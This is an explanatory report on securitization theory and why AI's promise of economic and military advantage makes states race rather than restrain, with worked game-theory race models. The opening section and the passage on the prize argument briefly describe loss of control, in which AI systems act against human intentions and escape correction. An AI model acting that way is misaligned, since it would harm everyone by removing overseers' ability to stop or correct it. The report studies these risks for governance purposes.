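# AI as both an existential threat and a strategic prize: why the promise of power makes a common danger harder to treat as one

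## How an issue becomes a threat to a nation or to humanity

Writers describe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Many researchers, and some heads of the companies that build it, regard it as a danger to everyone alive. Above all, they fear a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Governments hear these warnings, but they also see AI as a source of wealth and military strength that could put one country ahead of another.

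Some scholars of international politics suspect that a technology's promise of power weakens warnings about its danger. A government that expects to gain from a dangerous technology has a reason to keep building it, and to worry more about a rival's progress than about the technology itself. Nuclear weapons and fossil fuels seem to fit this pattern, since they have made the countries that use them stronger or richer while endangering people far beyond those countries. An asteroid on course for Earth offers no such benefit, and a natural pandemic offers hardly any. If AI resembles nuclear weapons and fossil fuels in this respect, agreement on restraint will be harder to reach than the size of the danger alone would suggest.

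Securitization theory is the main account in international relations of how a danger comes to count as a matter of survival, and whose survival. Much of the writing on AI as a shared threat borrows its vocabulary.

### The parts of a securitization

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). The theory grew out of work at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, which is why its school of thought is called the "Copenhagen School". According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), the school was responding to a dispute about what "security" meant. The word had traditionally referred to a state's capacity to defend itself against outside attack, but a new generation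 of scholars wanted it to cover poverty, human rights and the environment too. Buzan and his colleagues still defined security in terms of survival, but accepted that economic and environmental problems, as well as war, could threaten it. They then asked how an issue comes to be treated as a threat to survival.

Securitization requires a speaker, called the securitizing actor, who is usually a minister, a government or someone else whose word carries weight. The speaker claims that something threatens the existence of a referent object, which the speaker presents as having a claim to survive, and that the matter is urgent. The referent object is most often the state, but it can be an industry, a religious community or a species. An audience then accepts or rejects the claim. The audience may be the whole public or a small circle of officials and generals, depending on whose consent the speaker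 needs. If it accepts, the speaker can take extraordinary measures that the normal rules of politics would not permit.

The claim is what philosophers call a speech act, an utterance that does something as well as describing something, such as saying "I do" at a wedding. Wæver had already argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that when a state representative calls a development a matter of "security", they claim a special right to use whatever means will block it.

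Suppose a transport minister tells parliament that traffic accidents endanger the survival of the nation, and asks for the power to ban private cars by decree. The minister has made what the Copenhagen School calls a securitizing move, in which a speaker with authority claims that something threatens the existence of a referent object (here, the nation) and requests extraordinary measures. Parliament rejects the claim and the public goes on driving. The move has failed because the audience did not accept it, and road safety remains part of the ordinary business of government, managed through budgets and speed limits that are open to debate.

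Terrorism kills far fewer people each year than traffic does, as Critical Legal Thinking points out. Yet after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American leaders called terrorism a threat to the nation, Congress and most of the public agreed, and the government began mass surveillance, curbed civil rights and fought wars abroad. The president's speech had the same parts as the minister's but a different audience.

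Securitization theory sorts issues into those that nobody in politics addresses, those that governments handle by normal procedure, and those that a securitizing actor has moved beyond normal procedure. Scholars use the term desecuritization for when an issue is no longer treated as an emergency and returns to ordinary debate.

### What the label does not settle

How an issue comes to be treated as a threat doesn't show how dangerous it is, whether the issue is terrorism or driving. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) states that a successful securitization means someone persuasively portrayed an issue as a danger to survival, and that the portrayal may be false. *Conceptualizing Security*, published by E-International Relations, quotes a later remark of Wæver's that "securityness" is a quality "not of threats but of their handling". It is also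 possible that no one who warns of a real danger is believed. Whether a government treats AI as an emergency is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous AI is, and better evidence has to come from the technology itself.

The founders of the theory were wary of the process they described. Wæver thought that power holders could always declare an issue a matter of security to gain control over it, and he saw no easy way to prevent this. Another worry is the security dilemma, in which one state arms or prepares to feel safer, other states cannot tell whether it means to defend or attack, and they take precautions that leave everyone less safe.

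Critics reply that some dangers deserve emergency treatment, usually citing climate change. *Progressive and regressive securitisation*, which studies Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, focuses the moral judgement on the referent object, meaning whom or what the emergency is meant to protect. That approach seems more useful for AI, because a government can be persuaded to treat AI as an emergency without being persuaded to protect humanity. It may instead conclude that it must develop powerful AI before its rivals do.

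### Why a nation is easier to defend than humanity

The original theory dealt mostly with states and similar collectives, which treat one another as friends or enemies. Buzan and Wæver (2009) call this the middle level of world politics, between individuals and the international system as a whole. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, their article, added the idea of macrosecuritization, which is securitization above the level of the single state. A macrosecuritization also gathers smaller securitizations under it. During the Cold War, governments on both sides presented local conflicts as episodes in a single struggle between communism and the free world. The referent object, or the thing to be defended, was a bloc of states. For AI, the important version is wider still, with humanity as the referent object.

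Buzan and Wæver expected most of the activity to stay at the middle level because states easily construct one another as threats, while those who speak for the individual or for the whole system struggle to find an audience. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who paraphrase the 2009 argument, add the likely mechanism: a state or a civilization faces a clearly defined "other", which strengthens its members' sense of who they are. Even the enormous Cold War blocs could define themselves against each other, but humanity as a whole has no such "other".

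The language of security also centers on the state. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) describes national security as security "against" a threatening other whom the state must deter. Wæver (1995) went further, holding that the concept of security refers to the state and that no literature or tradition of "security" existed in any other terms.

That last claim is no longer true as he stated it. *Existential security* (Sears, 2020) set out a framework for security policy centred on the survival of humanity, and Lewis-Jones has since applied the idea to nuclear weapons. But a scholarly literature doesn't guarantee an audience, and states still control the armies and budgets. No world body has the authority to speak or act for humanity, so the great powers decide whether such warnings succeed. The theory of failure in Sears's dissertation starts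 from this point (the abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*).

The argument that groups hold together against an "other" predicts a tendency, without a measure of its strength. AI may also fit the argument poorly. Unlike an asteroid, which has no intentions, an AI system that pursued its own ends against human wishes would look much like an adversary, and could in principle give humanity the "other" it lacks. It is unclear whether people would see a machine as an adversary before it had done serious harm, whereas they can already see a rival government as one.

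### Two frames for AI

The humanity frame describes AI as a threat to everyone that calls for shared restraint. Its best-known expression is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The sentence also lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Those two dangers differ greatly in what they offer states, and the signatories did not have to say which one AI resembles more.

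The sentence names no measures, but scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, proposed some in statements issued from Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024. They warned of catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity and asked for joint technical research and "a prudent international governance regime". People who use the humanity frame want governments to act together and to accept limits on their own conduct in exchange for limits on everyone else's.

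Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the tone of the one-sentence statement as threat-based, because it invokes extinction and groups AI with dangers that have called for exceptional treatment. They class the scientists' statements, which are urgent but aim at precaution and steady regulation, as risk-based. In threat-based language, a government defends against a direct harm and may justify secrecy and wide discretion on that basis. In risk-based language, it works on the conditions that could lead to harm, adds safety margins and keeps watching. Presenting AI as a danger to humanity therefore does not have to come with a demand for emergency powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk management and think it more likely to sustain cooperation.

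In the national frame, AI is a matter of one nation's security, and the threat is a rival's lead. An executive order that President Trump signed in 2019 has a section headed, in part, "Protection of the United States Advantage in AI Technologies". The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went much further in 2024. It recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. People who use this frame want their government to build AI faster, bring it into the armed forces and keep the best of it from the rival.

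The referent object alone does not reliably distinguish the two frames. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is concerned with protecting the "free world", which is much larger than one nation. But the threat it describes is still chiefly China, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells rightly classify it under the national frame. Conversely, a government might fear, for purely national reasons, that AI will help someone make a biological weapon. It might then require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which would make every other country safer too.

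Even rivalry can lead a state to reduce a shared danger. If Washington made American companies guard the weights of their best models (the numbers that make up a trained system) to stop China from copying them, terrorists would also find them harder to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that whether speakers say a nation or humanity is threatened matters less than how they describe the threat and which measures governments take. Drawing on the nuclear case, Lewis-Jones takes the compatible view that security for humanity will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their national interest.

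These arguments rest on plausible cases, and the same sources include cases that point the other way. A state that sees AI mainly as a contest is likely to militarise it, spend more on the race and take less care, and agreements become harder to reach. At the extreme, a country that believed its rival was close to a decisive system might bomb the rival's data centres. Concern for one's own country is compatible with either frame, so the national frame is distinguished by the belief that the danger lies in the other side's lead.

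Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that it was mostly scientists and technical organisations who framed AI as a threat to humanity, while government bodies spoke of national security, sometimes as a contest with adversaries and sometimes as a matter for regulation. They selected the twenty-five texts they studied, which concern the United States. The sample shows that both framings exist but is too limited to show how common each is among governments.

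### The strategic prize

A frame is a way of describing AI. A strategic prize is an economic or military benefit that a state can gain from the hazardous thing itself and that improves the state's position against rivals.

A common danger is also a strategic prize only if the benefit comes from the dangerous thing itself and gives one state a relative gain, meaning that it puts that state ahead of another. A country that develops the first vaccine may profit during a pandemic, but its profit comes from the cure, so it has no reason to protect the virus. A benefit that reached every country equally would not meet the second condition, because it would leave no state ahead. A nuclear weapon meets both conditions. The same destructive power endangers humanity and frightens an enemy, so a state cannot give up the danger and keep the advantage.

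It also matters who benefits and who bears the harm. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, its author's summary of a journal article on the history of the bomb, argues that today's citizens and leaders receive most of the benefit of nuclear weapons, chiefly a lower chance of major war, while most of the expected harm falls on foreigners, other species and people not yet born. Keeping the weapons could then be a reasonable gamble for each generation but a terrible one for all of them together. The author thinks the same reasoning may extend to AI, though with less confidence than in the nuclear case.

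The mere expectation of a prize can also motivate governments to compete. A government that believes AI will decide the next war has the same motive to race whether or not it is right, at least until any mistake becomes clear.

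## The argument that a prize weakens the case for common restraint

No government outlives the extinction of its own citizens, so a credible warning of human extinction ought to move all of them. The argument about strategic prizes offers an explanation of why states might hear such a warning, and even believe it, without holding back. It has four steps:

1. The hazard and the benefit come from the same thing, so a state cannot give up one and keep the other.
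2. The benefit goes to the state that holds the thing, while the harm falls on everyone.
3. A state that holds back therefore loses ground to rivals that do not.
4. Its leaders come to fear a rival's possession of the thing more than the thing itself.

Suppose a technology brings the country that holds it a benefit worth 10, and its expected harm, worth 100, falls evenly on 20 countries, including the holder. The holder's share of the harm is 5, so it gains 5 overall, while the world as a whole loses 90. If the country gives the technology up and a rival takes it, the country still bears harm of 5 and gets none of the benefit.

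Loss of control over AI fits this pattern less well, because a system that escaped human control would harm the country that built it too. A government might still go ahead if it thought the chance of disaster was small, or if it expected a rival to run the same risk anyway. The supposed reward is also enormous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some writers believe whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could take over the world. It warns that this possibility alone could set off an arms race.

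Different steps of the argument need different evidence. Formal models of a race show when a state that holds back loses its position and when it does not. The best evidence on the fear of a rival having the prize comes from the history of nuclear weapons, because historians know a good deal about what leaders thought. Fossil fuels help show how far a split between national benefit and shared harm can block restraint when there is less military rivalry. If the argument is right, states should cooperate more easily where the prize is small or absent, which can be checked against asteroids, pandemics, ozone loss and biological weapons. For AI itself, measurements of what the systems can do help show whether the benefit and the hazard have the same source, and the conduct of governments is evidence of what their leaders fear.

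Some critics deny that racing would improve a state's position. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. If the prize is decisive, a state that is behind has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes. Spies could also steal the leader's model weights, perhaps by bribing or threatening insiders. Rendall and colleagues add that at most one country can win, and that it may not be the United States. If these writers are right, a well-informed government has a selfish reason for restraint. The prize would then weaken the case for restraint only among governments that wrongly believe racing would benefit them, though there may be many of them.

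### Sears on why warnings fail

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, developed a theory of why states do not act on such warnings. He defended it as a doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023).

Sears calls the outcome macrosecuritization failure. It happens when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as a threat to humanity's existence and proposes extraordinary action to survive it, but states do not do enough to reduce or remove the danger. Under this definition, it would still be a failure if every government signed a declaration that AI endangers humanity and then carried on as before. Applying the definition also requires judging how much action would have been enough, which is difficult for a disaster that has not happened.

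His three main case studies, drawn from a list of ten issues, are the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014. The table gives the outcomes, and the right-hand column, added to his list, shows what a state could gain from the hazard itself.

| Issue | Outcome | What a state could gain from the hazard |
|---|---|---|
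| International control of atomic energy | Failure | A uniquely powerful weapon |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | At least partial success | The same weapon, which the great powers already had |
| Nuclear winter (cooling caused by smoke after a nuclear war) | At least partial success | Nothing from the cooling |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Failure | The arsenals that a ban would remove |
| Biological weapons | At least partial success | A weapon of disputed military value |
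| Ozone hole | At least partial success | Useful chemicals, with little effect on rivalry |
| Global warming | Failure | Cheap energy |
| Climate emergency | Failure | Cheap energy |
| Biodiversity loss | Failure | Land and resources, with little effect on rivalry |
| Artificial intelligence | Failure | Expected economic and military power |

Five of the six failures involve something that states badly want. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, one of the successes, is probably not a real exception, because the rule against new nuclear states protected the great powers' prize. It let them keep their own weapons while stopping others from getting them.

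Biodiversity loss is an exception. No country gains much on its rivals by destroying species, yet states have failed to stop the loss, so a warning can fail even without a prize. The list is also weak support for a general rule, because four of its ten issues concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, and anyone who already knows that cooperation failed can easily find a prize. Sears's judgment on AI also dates from 2022, before the best-known public warnings.

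Some of the outcomes are open to dispute. In his tribute *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023), a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, asks whether the ban on biological weapons should count as a success when the Soviet Union secretly broke it. He also proposes counting the control of anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming missiles, as a success. That case counts against the prize argument, because a working missile defence would have given either superpower a large advantage, yet both agreed to limit it.

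### Where the prize argument goes beyond Sears

Sears's own explanation is rivalry. The great powers can act on a threat when they agree that it endangers humanity, but if each sees it as a matter of national security, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the common danger. This explanation applies even to dangers that are of no use to anyone. Two hostile governments could fail to deflect an asteroid simply because neither trusted the other with the rockets.

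The prize argument implies that the same two rivals will find it harder to cooperate when each of them wants the dangerous thing. The Cold War offers a rough test, since the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals throughout but agreed on only some of the issues in the table. Rivalry alone does not easily explain why they agreed on some and not others, although its intensity varied over the years.

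The comparison with asteroids and natural pandemics also falls outside Sears's subject. His 2020 article covers only threats that originate in human action and could cause at least the collapse of civilization. Such threats usually come from something somebody wanted to do, so few of his cases are hazards with no benefit.

In one passage, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells come close to joining the two ideas. They expect a government's choice between fighting a shared danger and beating a rival to depend on how risky it thinks AI is and how hostile it feels towards its adversaries. They add that both factors interact with the competitive advantage the government expects from AI. On this view, the prize makes existing hostility more damaging. This is a weaker claim than that the prize alone causes the failure, and it seems easier to defend.

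Other scholars explain the failures without mentioning a prize. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find that policy makers tend to "eternalize" such threats, treating them as lasting conditions that humanity can live with. Lewis-Jones points to ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. Established nuclear routines help to meet that need, so giving up the weapons would unsettle a state even if it lost no military advantage. Both explanations are plausible but hard to test against the prize argument. Uchaev and Kvartalnov studied nuclear weapons and climate change, and Lewis-Jones studied nuclear weapons. States benefit from the causes of both dangers, which may make it easier for governments to live with them.

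### How a prize could act through Sears's three variables

Sears names three things that influence whether the great powers adopt the humanity frame or the national frame: the stability of the distribution of power between states, the power and interests of the domestic actors who try to persuade the government, and what political leaders believe about the threats. A prize could affect all three.

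A new source of power, unlike an approaching asteroid, might change which country is strongest, and it can unsettle governments before anyone has it. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth between states as a cause of war. AI could produce such a shift quickly if AI systems help to build better ones. Governments also cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, so two of them may disagree about which is ahead. An appeal to safety alone would leave out what governments want. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), research on international security that compares AI with nuclear weapons looks for strategies that manage the risks while also addressing the strategic interests of those involved.

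A prize gives some people within a country a way to profit from pursuing it. They can tell their government that its interests are the same as theirs, whereas nobody makes a similar case for ignoring an approaching asteroid. When the American government asked for advice on an AI action plan in 2025, Amazon replied that open markets and support for new technology would do most for both the economy and national security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes the reply, argues that policymakers who equate AI leadership with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation".

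A prize also brings defence institutions into the discussion, and they tend to describe AI in the terms of their own work. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labelled passages by theme in a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Militarization accounted for 10.67% of the labels in the report and 1.60% in the order, while regulation accounted for 3.34% in the report and 20.32% in the order. The report referred to China 696 times. The comparison covers only two documents, written under different presidents, so it cannot separate the effect of the institution from that of the administration. The results are still consistent with Sears's view that it matters which domestic actors the government listens to.

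Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, since nobody has any experience of it. A leader who did so consistently would dismiss the promise of world domination along with the danger. But lesser AI systems could still bring money and military strength, which a leader can want without believing in superintelligence. The prize can therefore seem real even to leaders who think the worst danger is imaginary. Rendall and colleagues also see an advantage in this disbelief, because a government that does not expect a rival to build superintelligence has less reason to start a war to prevent it.

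### When the power and the danger are one capability

Scholars usually identify great powers by measures such as the size of their armies. In a 2021 paper, Sears proposed instead that a state is a great power if its capabilities could threaten the existence of humanity. Belfield sums up this test as "who can destroy the world?" Sears applied it to eight leading states and three dangers: nuclear war, climate change and AI. Only China, Russia and the United States qualified.

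By Sears's test, a state that gave up every capability that could destroy humanity would no longer be a great power. That follows from the definition, which cannot show that being dangerous brings any benefit. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes that further claim about nuclear weapons, saying that they gave influence to the states that had them and led to an arms race. The paper, by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the head of a company that supplies data for AI, is a proposal for deterring dangerous AI projects. Climate change fits Sears's test less neatly, because a country benefits from the energy and industry that warm the planet, not from the ability to warm it.

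It is unclear who first argued that AI differs from asteroids and pandemics because people want AI for its own sake. *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the contrast plainly: a significant part of the world's economy goes into making AI more capable, whereas investors do not put tens of billions of dollars into superviruses and nobody pays supervirus engineers millions a year.

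That contrast is about private money, and it leaves asteroids out. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* addresses governments, explaining that the great powers race to lead in AI because leadership offers both economic and military advantages. A government might want an engineered virus as a weapon but has no use for a natural pandemic, and neither text claims that the two are alike in this respect.

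The same web page distinguishes nuclear power from nuclear weapons, which it calls quite different technologies. The distinction matters for the first step of the argument because a country could in principle have the benefit of nuclear electricity without having bombs, although deterrence comes from the bomb. The division is harder to draw with AI, because a sufficiently general system could do both commercial research and military planning. Whether the dangerous systems are also the valuable ones is a factual question, and the answer may differ from system to system.

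### What makes a prize hard to give up

Some benefits weaken restraint more than others. Four properties seem to matter most: whether the benefit is exclusive, whether its value is relative, whether it comes early, and whether it has no substitute. A prize may have some of these properties and lack others.

A prize is exclusive if its holder can keep others from having it. The claim that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world depends heavily on the technology being exclusive. If a rival could steal the model weights within weeks, the leader would have paid for a technology that both sides then had. Controlling the materials needed to build a technology can make it more exclusive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare AI chips to uranium and want governments to know where the chips are, so that "rogue actors" cannot smuggle them.

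Relative gain is a separate matter, because a prize that several states share can still help some more than others. Rendall and colleagues describe ways advanced AI might benefit everybody, by making scarcity less of a reason to fight or by helping inspectors monitor arms agreements. A government that cared only about such benefits would have little reason to fear a rival's success. Prestige is at the other extreme, since one country can have more of it only if others have less, so competition for it can be fierce even when the material reward is modest. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a 2022 study by Barnhart which found that prestige was important in the US-Soviet space race.

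A prize weakens the case for restraint more when its benefit arrives before any visible harm, because today's leaders make the decision and later ones may face the consequences. AI appears to fit this pattern, at least for loss of control. Companies already rely on AI to write much of the code they use to build new AI, while the systems that researchers fear most do not yet exist. An early benefit can also make people overconfident. Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success in making AI follow human intentions will lead governments to relax, as they believe has happened with nuclear deterrence.

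Lastly, a state has less to lose from restraint if it can get the same benefit in a safer way. For AI, the most likely substitute is narrow AI, which is limited to a particular field such as weather forecasting or drug design. If a collection of narrow systems could deliver most of the wealth and military strength that governments want, they would give up fairly little by agreeing not to build superintelligence, but they would give up much more if only general systems could deliver it. Rivals must also accept the substitute, because a country that gives up the more powerful version will want to know that others have done so too.

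These properties can offset one another. A prize that is relative but easy to copy may set off a frantic race and then disappoint the winner. A prize with a good substitute may be easy to give up even if it is exclusive and brings immediate benefits. So AI's value alone does not put it in the same class as the bomb.

### Whether the prize is a product of talk

Securitization theory suggests an objection: if people make something a matter of security by speaking of it that way, they may create the prize in the same way. Leicht makes a case of this kind in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, written in March 2025, a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. He objected to the assumption in *Superintelligence Strategy* that national security agencies would soon take a leading role in AI.

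Leicht saw little sign of it. Military contracts for AI were a tiny part of the American defence budget. When President Trump announced Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian risks and benefits. The Chinese government was involved with its AI companies about as much as with its car makers, and much less than with its arms manufacturers. Leicht also doubted that the military value of current general AI systems came close to their economic value. He pointed out that computers and the internet had become strategically important while remaining mostly in private hands.

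Yet many people spoke of a security takeover as certain, and Leicht thought some of them had something to gain from saying so. An established AI company could use government ties to shut out newcomers. A defence contractor could expect more business. Advocates of AI safety could hope that Republicans who disliked regulating a commercial product would agree to make a strategic one safer. Other people then adapted their proposals to this prediction, which helped make it come true. Leicht warned that the change would be hard to undo once information was secret and companies were settled in defence work. He acknowledged that he might be wrong and that AI might matter more to national security than he thought.

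Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, says the excitement about artificial general intelligence makes him suspicious, because people use the term for everything from human-level ability to a new form of life. A government racing to build something so poorly defined may be pursuing a capability that has only been promised. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, also describe the American belief in a race as a "narrative" and write that China does not yet seem bent on reaching superintelligence.

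Leicht's evidence is now old, however. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump proclaiming in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is very different from the civilian emphasis Leicht had noticed. The quotation fits both the view that AI's strategic value was real all along and the view that the prophecy fulfilled itself.

The difference matters less to the argument about prizes than it first appears, because a mistaken hope of advantage can start a race just as a sound one can. Talk also can't create that hope on its own. No speech could persuade a state that an asteroid on course for Earth would make it stronger, whereas AI already does valuable work. Leicht's own account still includes a prize, because he describes commercial AI as a source of American economic power and of leverage over other countries. He shows that the military side of the prize depends partly on choices. If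 he is right, governments and companies could weaken the pull towards a race by keeping AI mainly civilian, which they could not do if the prize came entirely from the technology itself.

### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?*, doubt that the humanity frame is as harmless as it has seemed so far in this report, where it has been the better alternative that a prize tends to defeat. Responding to Sears's 2020 article, they ask who decides what "humanity" is and what protecting it requires. Powerful states have in the past excluded some people from full humanity, and have justified wars and interventions as the defence of human life. Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" could pursue its own interests in humanity's name.

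Hobson and Corry also question whether the idea of security can be extended from the nation to the planet without the habits that came with it. Governments began to speak of "national security" around the 1940s, as part of a contest between sovereign states that allowed secrecy and emergency powers. Applying the same habits to every possible risk to humanity could justify measures with no natural end. Hobson and Corry's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, in which he considered whether a world where small groups could build terrible weapons might need constant surveillance of everyone. They regard this as a warning of where uncritical talk of security leads.

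Sears had seen part of the problem. Belfield quotes him admitting in 2020 that his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference in the aim of 'creating humanity'", and asking who defines humanity and for what ends.

The objection counts against giving anyone unlimited powers in humanity's name, but it does not show that the dangers are unreal or that states would be wrong to accept equal limits. If anything, it adds a reason why a prize makes restraint harder. A state that already holds a prize can use the language of common danger to keep others from getting it, much as the rule against new nuclear states left existing arsenals in place. Governments without the prize can see this, so when the country with the most advanced AI asks everyone to stop, its rivals have to work out whether it fears the technology or wants to keep its lead, and both may well be true.

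## Models of a race for something dangerous

States can fail to deal with a common danger even when none of them stands to gain from it. Global public goods benefit every country, whoever provides them. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett classifies these goods by whose efforts they depend on. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the single best effort, since one capable state can do it for everyone. Controlling a pandemic often depends on the weakest link, because one country that cannot contain an outbreak may let it spread to all the others. Cutting carbon emissions depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Other goods depend on mutual restraint, where states have to agree not to do something.

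Suppose an asteroid would do 100 in damage to each of two capable states, and deflecting it would cost 10. Each would like the other to pay, so both might waste time waiting, but neither would accept a loss of 100 to save 10. Free-riding is more dangerous when deflection is expensive, or when the asteroid threatens only a country without rockets. Suppose instead that both states must spend 10 to contain a pandemic, or else both lose 100. Each will gladly spend the money if it expects the other to, but will waste it if the other fails. A weak country may want to do its part but lack the clinics and laboratories, which gives its richer neighbours a selfish reason to pay for them. Money, help and reassurance can fix these failures, because no state has to give up anything it wanted.

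### A worked example with two states

Now suppose that a dangerous technology is also worth having. Two rival states each decide once whether to build it. If only one builds it and nothing goes wrong, the builder gains V and its rival loses L. If both build it, the advantages cancel out. Each project has an independent probability q of causing a catastrophe, which wipes out any gain and makes both states lose C.

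A lone builder expects (1−q)V − qC, and its rival expects −(1−q)L − qC. If V and L are both 40, C is 200 and q is 0.10, the lone builder expects 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 200 = 16, and its rival expects −56. If both build, the chance that at least one project goes wrong is 19%, so each expects −0.19 × 200 = −38. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 0, 0 | −56, 16 |
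| A builds | 16, −56 | −38, −38 |

A does better by building whatever B does, getting 16 rather than 0 if B doesn't build and −38 rather than −56 if B does. The same is true for B, so both build and each ends up with −38, when both could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments will build even if they fully believe that each project has a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster.

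If its rival abstains, a state does better by building when (1−q)V > qC. If its rival builds, it does better by building too when L > qC. This second condition expresses the fourth step of the prize argument, that the state fears its rival having the thing more than it fears the thing itself. With the same V, L and C, the first condition fails once q exceeds 1/6 and the second once q exceeds 1/5. Between those values, each state abstains only if the other does. At q = 0.18, for example, a state building alone would expect to lose 3.2, so neither wants to start. But if its rival has already started, a state expects to lose 65.5 by joining in and 68.8 by holding back. Above 1/5, neither state builds, whatever it expects the other to do.

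If V and L are both zero, neither state builds at any q above zero, even if the two governments detest each other.

The prisoner's dilemma requires both the hope of getting ahead, V, and the fear of falling behind, L. A purely defensive state, with V at zero and L at 40, builds only if its rival does, and only while q is below 1/5. A state that wants the advantage but would lose nothing from a rival's success, with V at 40 and L at zero, builds only if it expects its rival not to.

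The thresholds also depend on how much weight decision-makers give the catastrophe. If C were 20,000 instead of 200, both thresholds would drop to about 0.2%, and a risk that small would be enough to stop both states. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton said that three in a million was the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

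Governments may also disagree about q. If, with the original numbers, one state puts it at 5% and the other at 18%, the first builds whatever its rival does. The second would have abstained if the first had, but now it builds too. Rendall and colleagues refer to this danger by Nick Bostrom's term, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for all.

The example leaves out a great deal. Real governments decide again and again, so they can reward restraint and punish cheating, which often makes cooperation easier. They can also inspect each other, trade favours or attack. Companies build most AI, and they may value winning differently than governments do. A country might even gain from a rival's success if cures and cheap goods spread across borders, which would make L small or negative. No one knows the true values for AI, and estimates of its benefits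 and risks vary widely. Perhaps most seriously, the example treats q as fixed, when builders can choose how careful to be.

### When care slows a team down

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is assigned a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that it succeeds rather than causing a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of disaster.

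A team that builds a successful AI gets 1, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the others get 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ determines how much cutting corners helps a team win. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race and recklessness adds little. When μ is close to zero, recklessness is almost the only way to win, and the teams take no precautions.

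When nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety slightly gains a slightly better chance of winning but makes its own victory more dangerous. The two effects balance when safety equals μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. Similar calculations cover the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

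| Teams, enmity and capability range | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk, unless it is already zero. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. The risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. If two teams know they are close, the one behind has a reason to cut corners, which gives the leader a reason to do the same.

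Enmity matters more to the prize argument than the value of the technology. If enmity (e) is zero, every team chooses complete safety, even though a successful AI is worth far more than a disaster. The race becomes dangerous because each team wants to be the one that succeeds. This fits the earlier distinction between shared benefits and relative gains.

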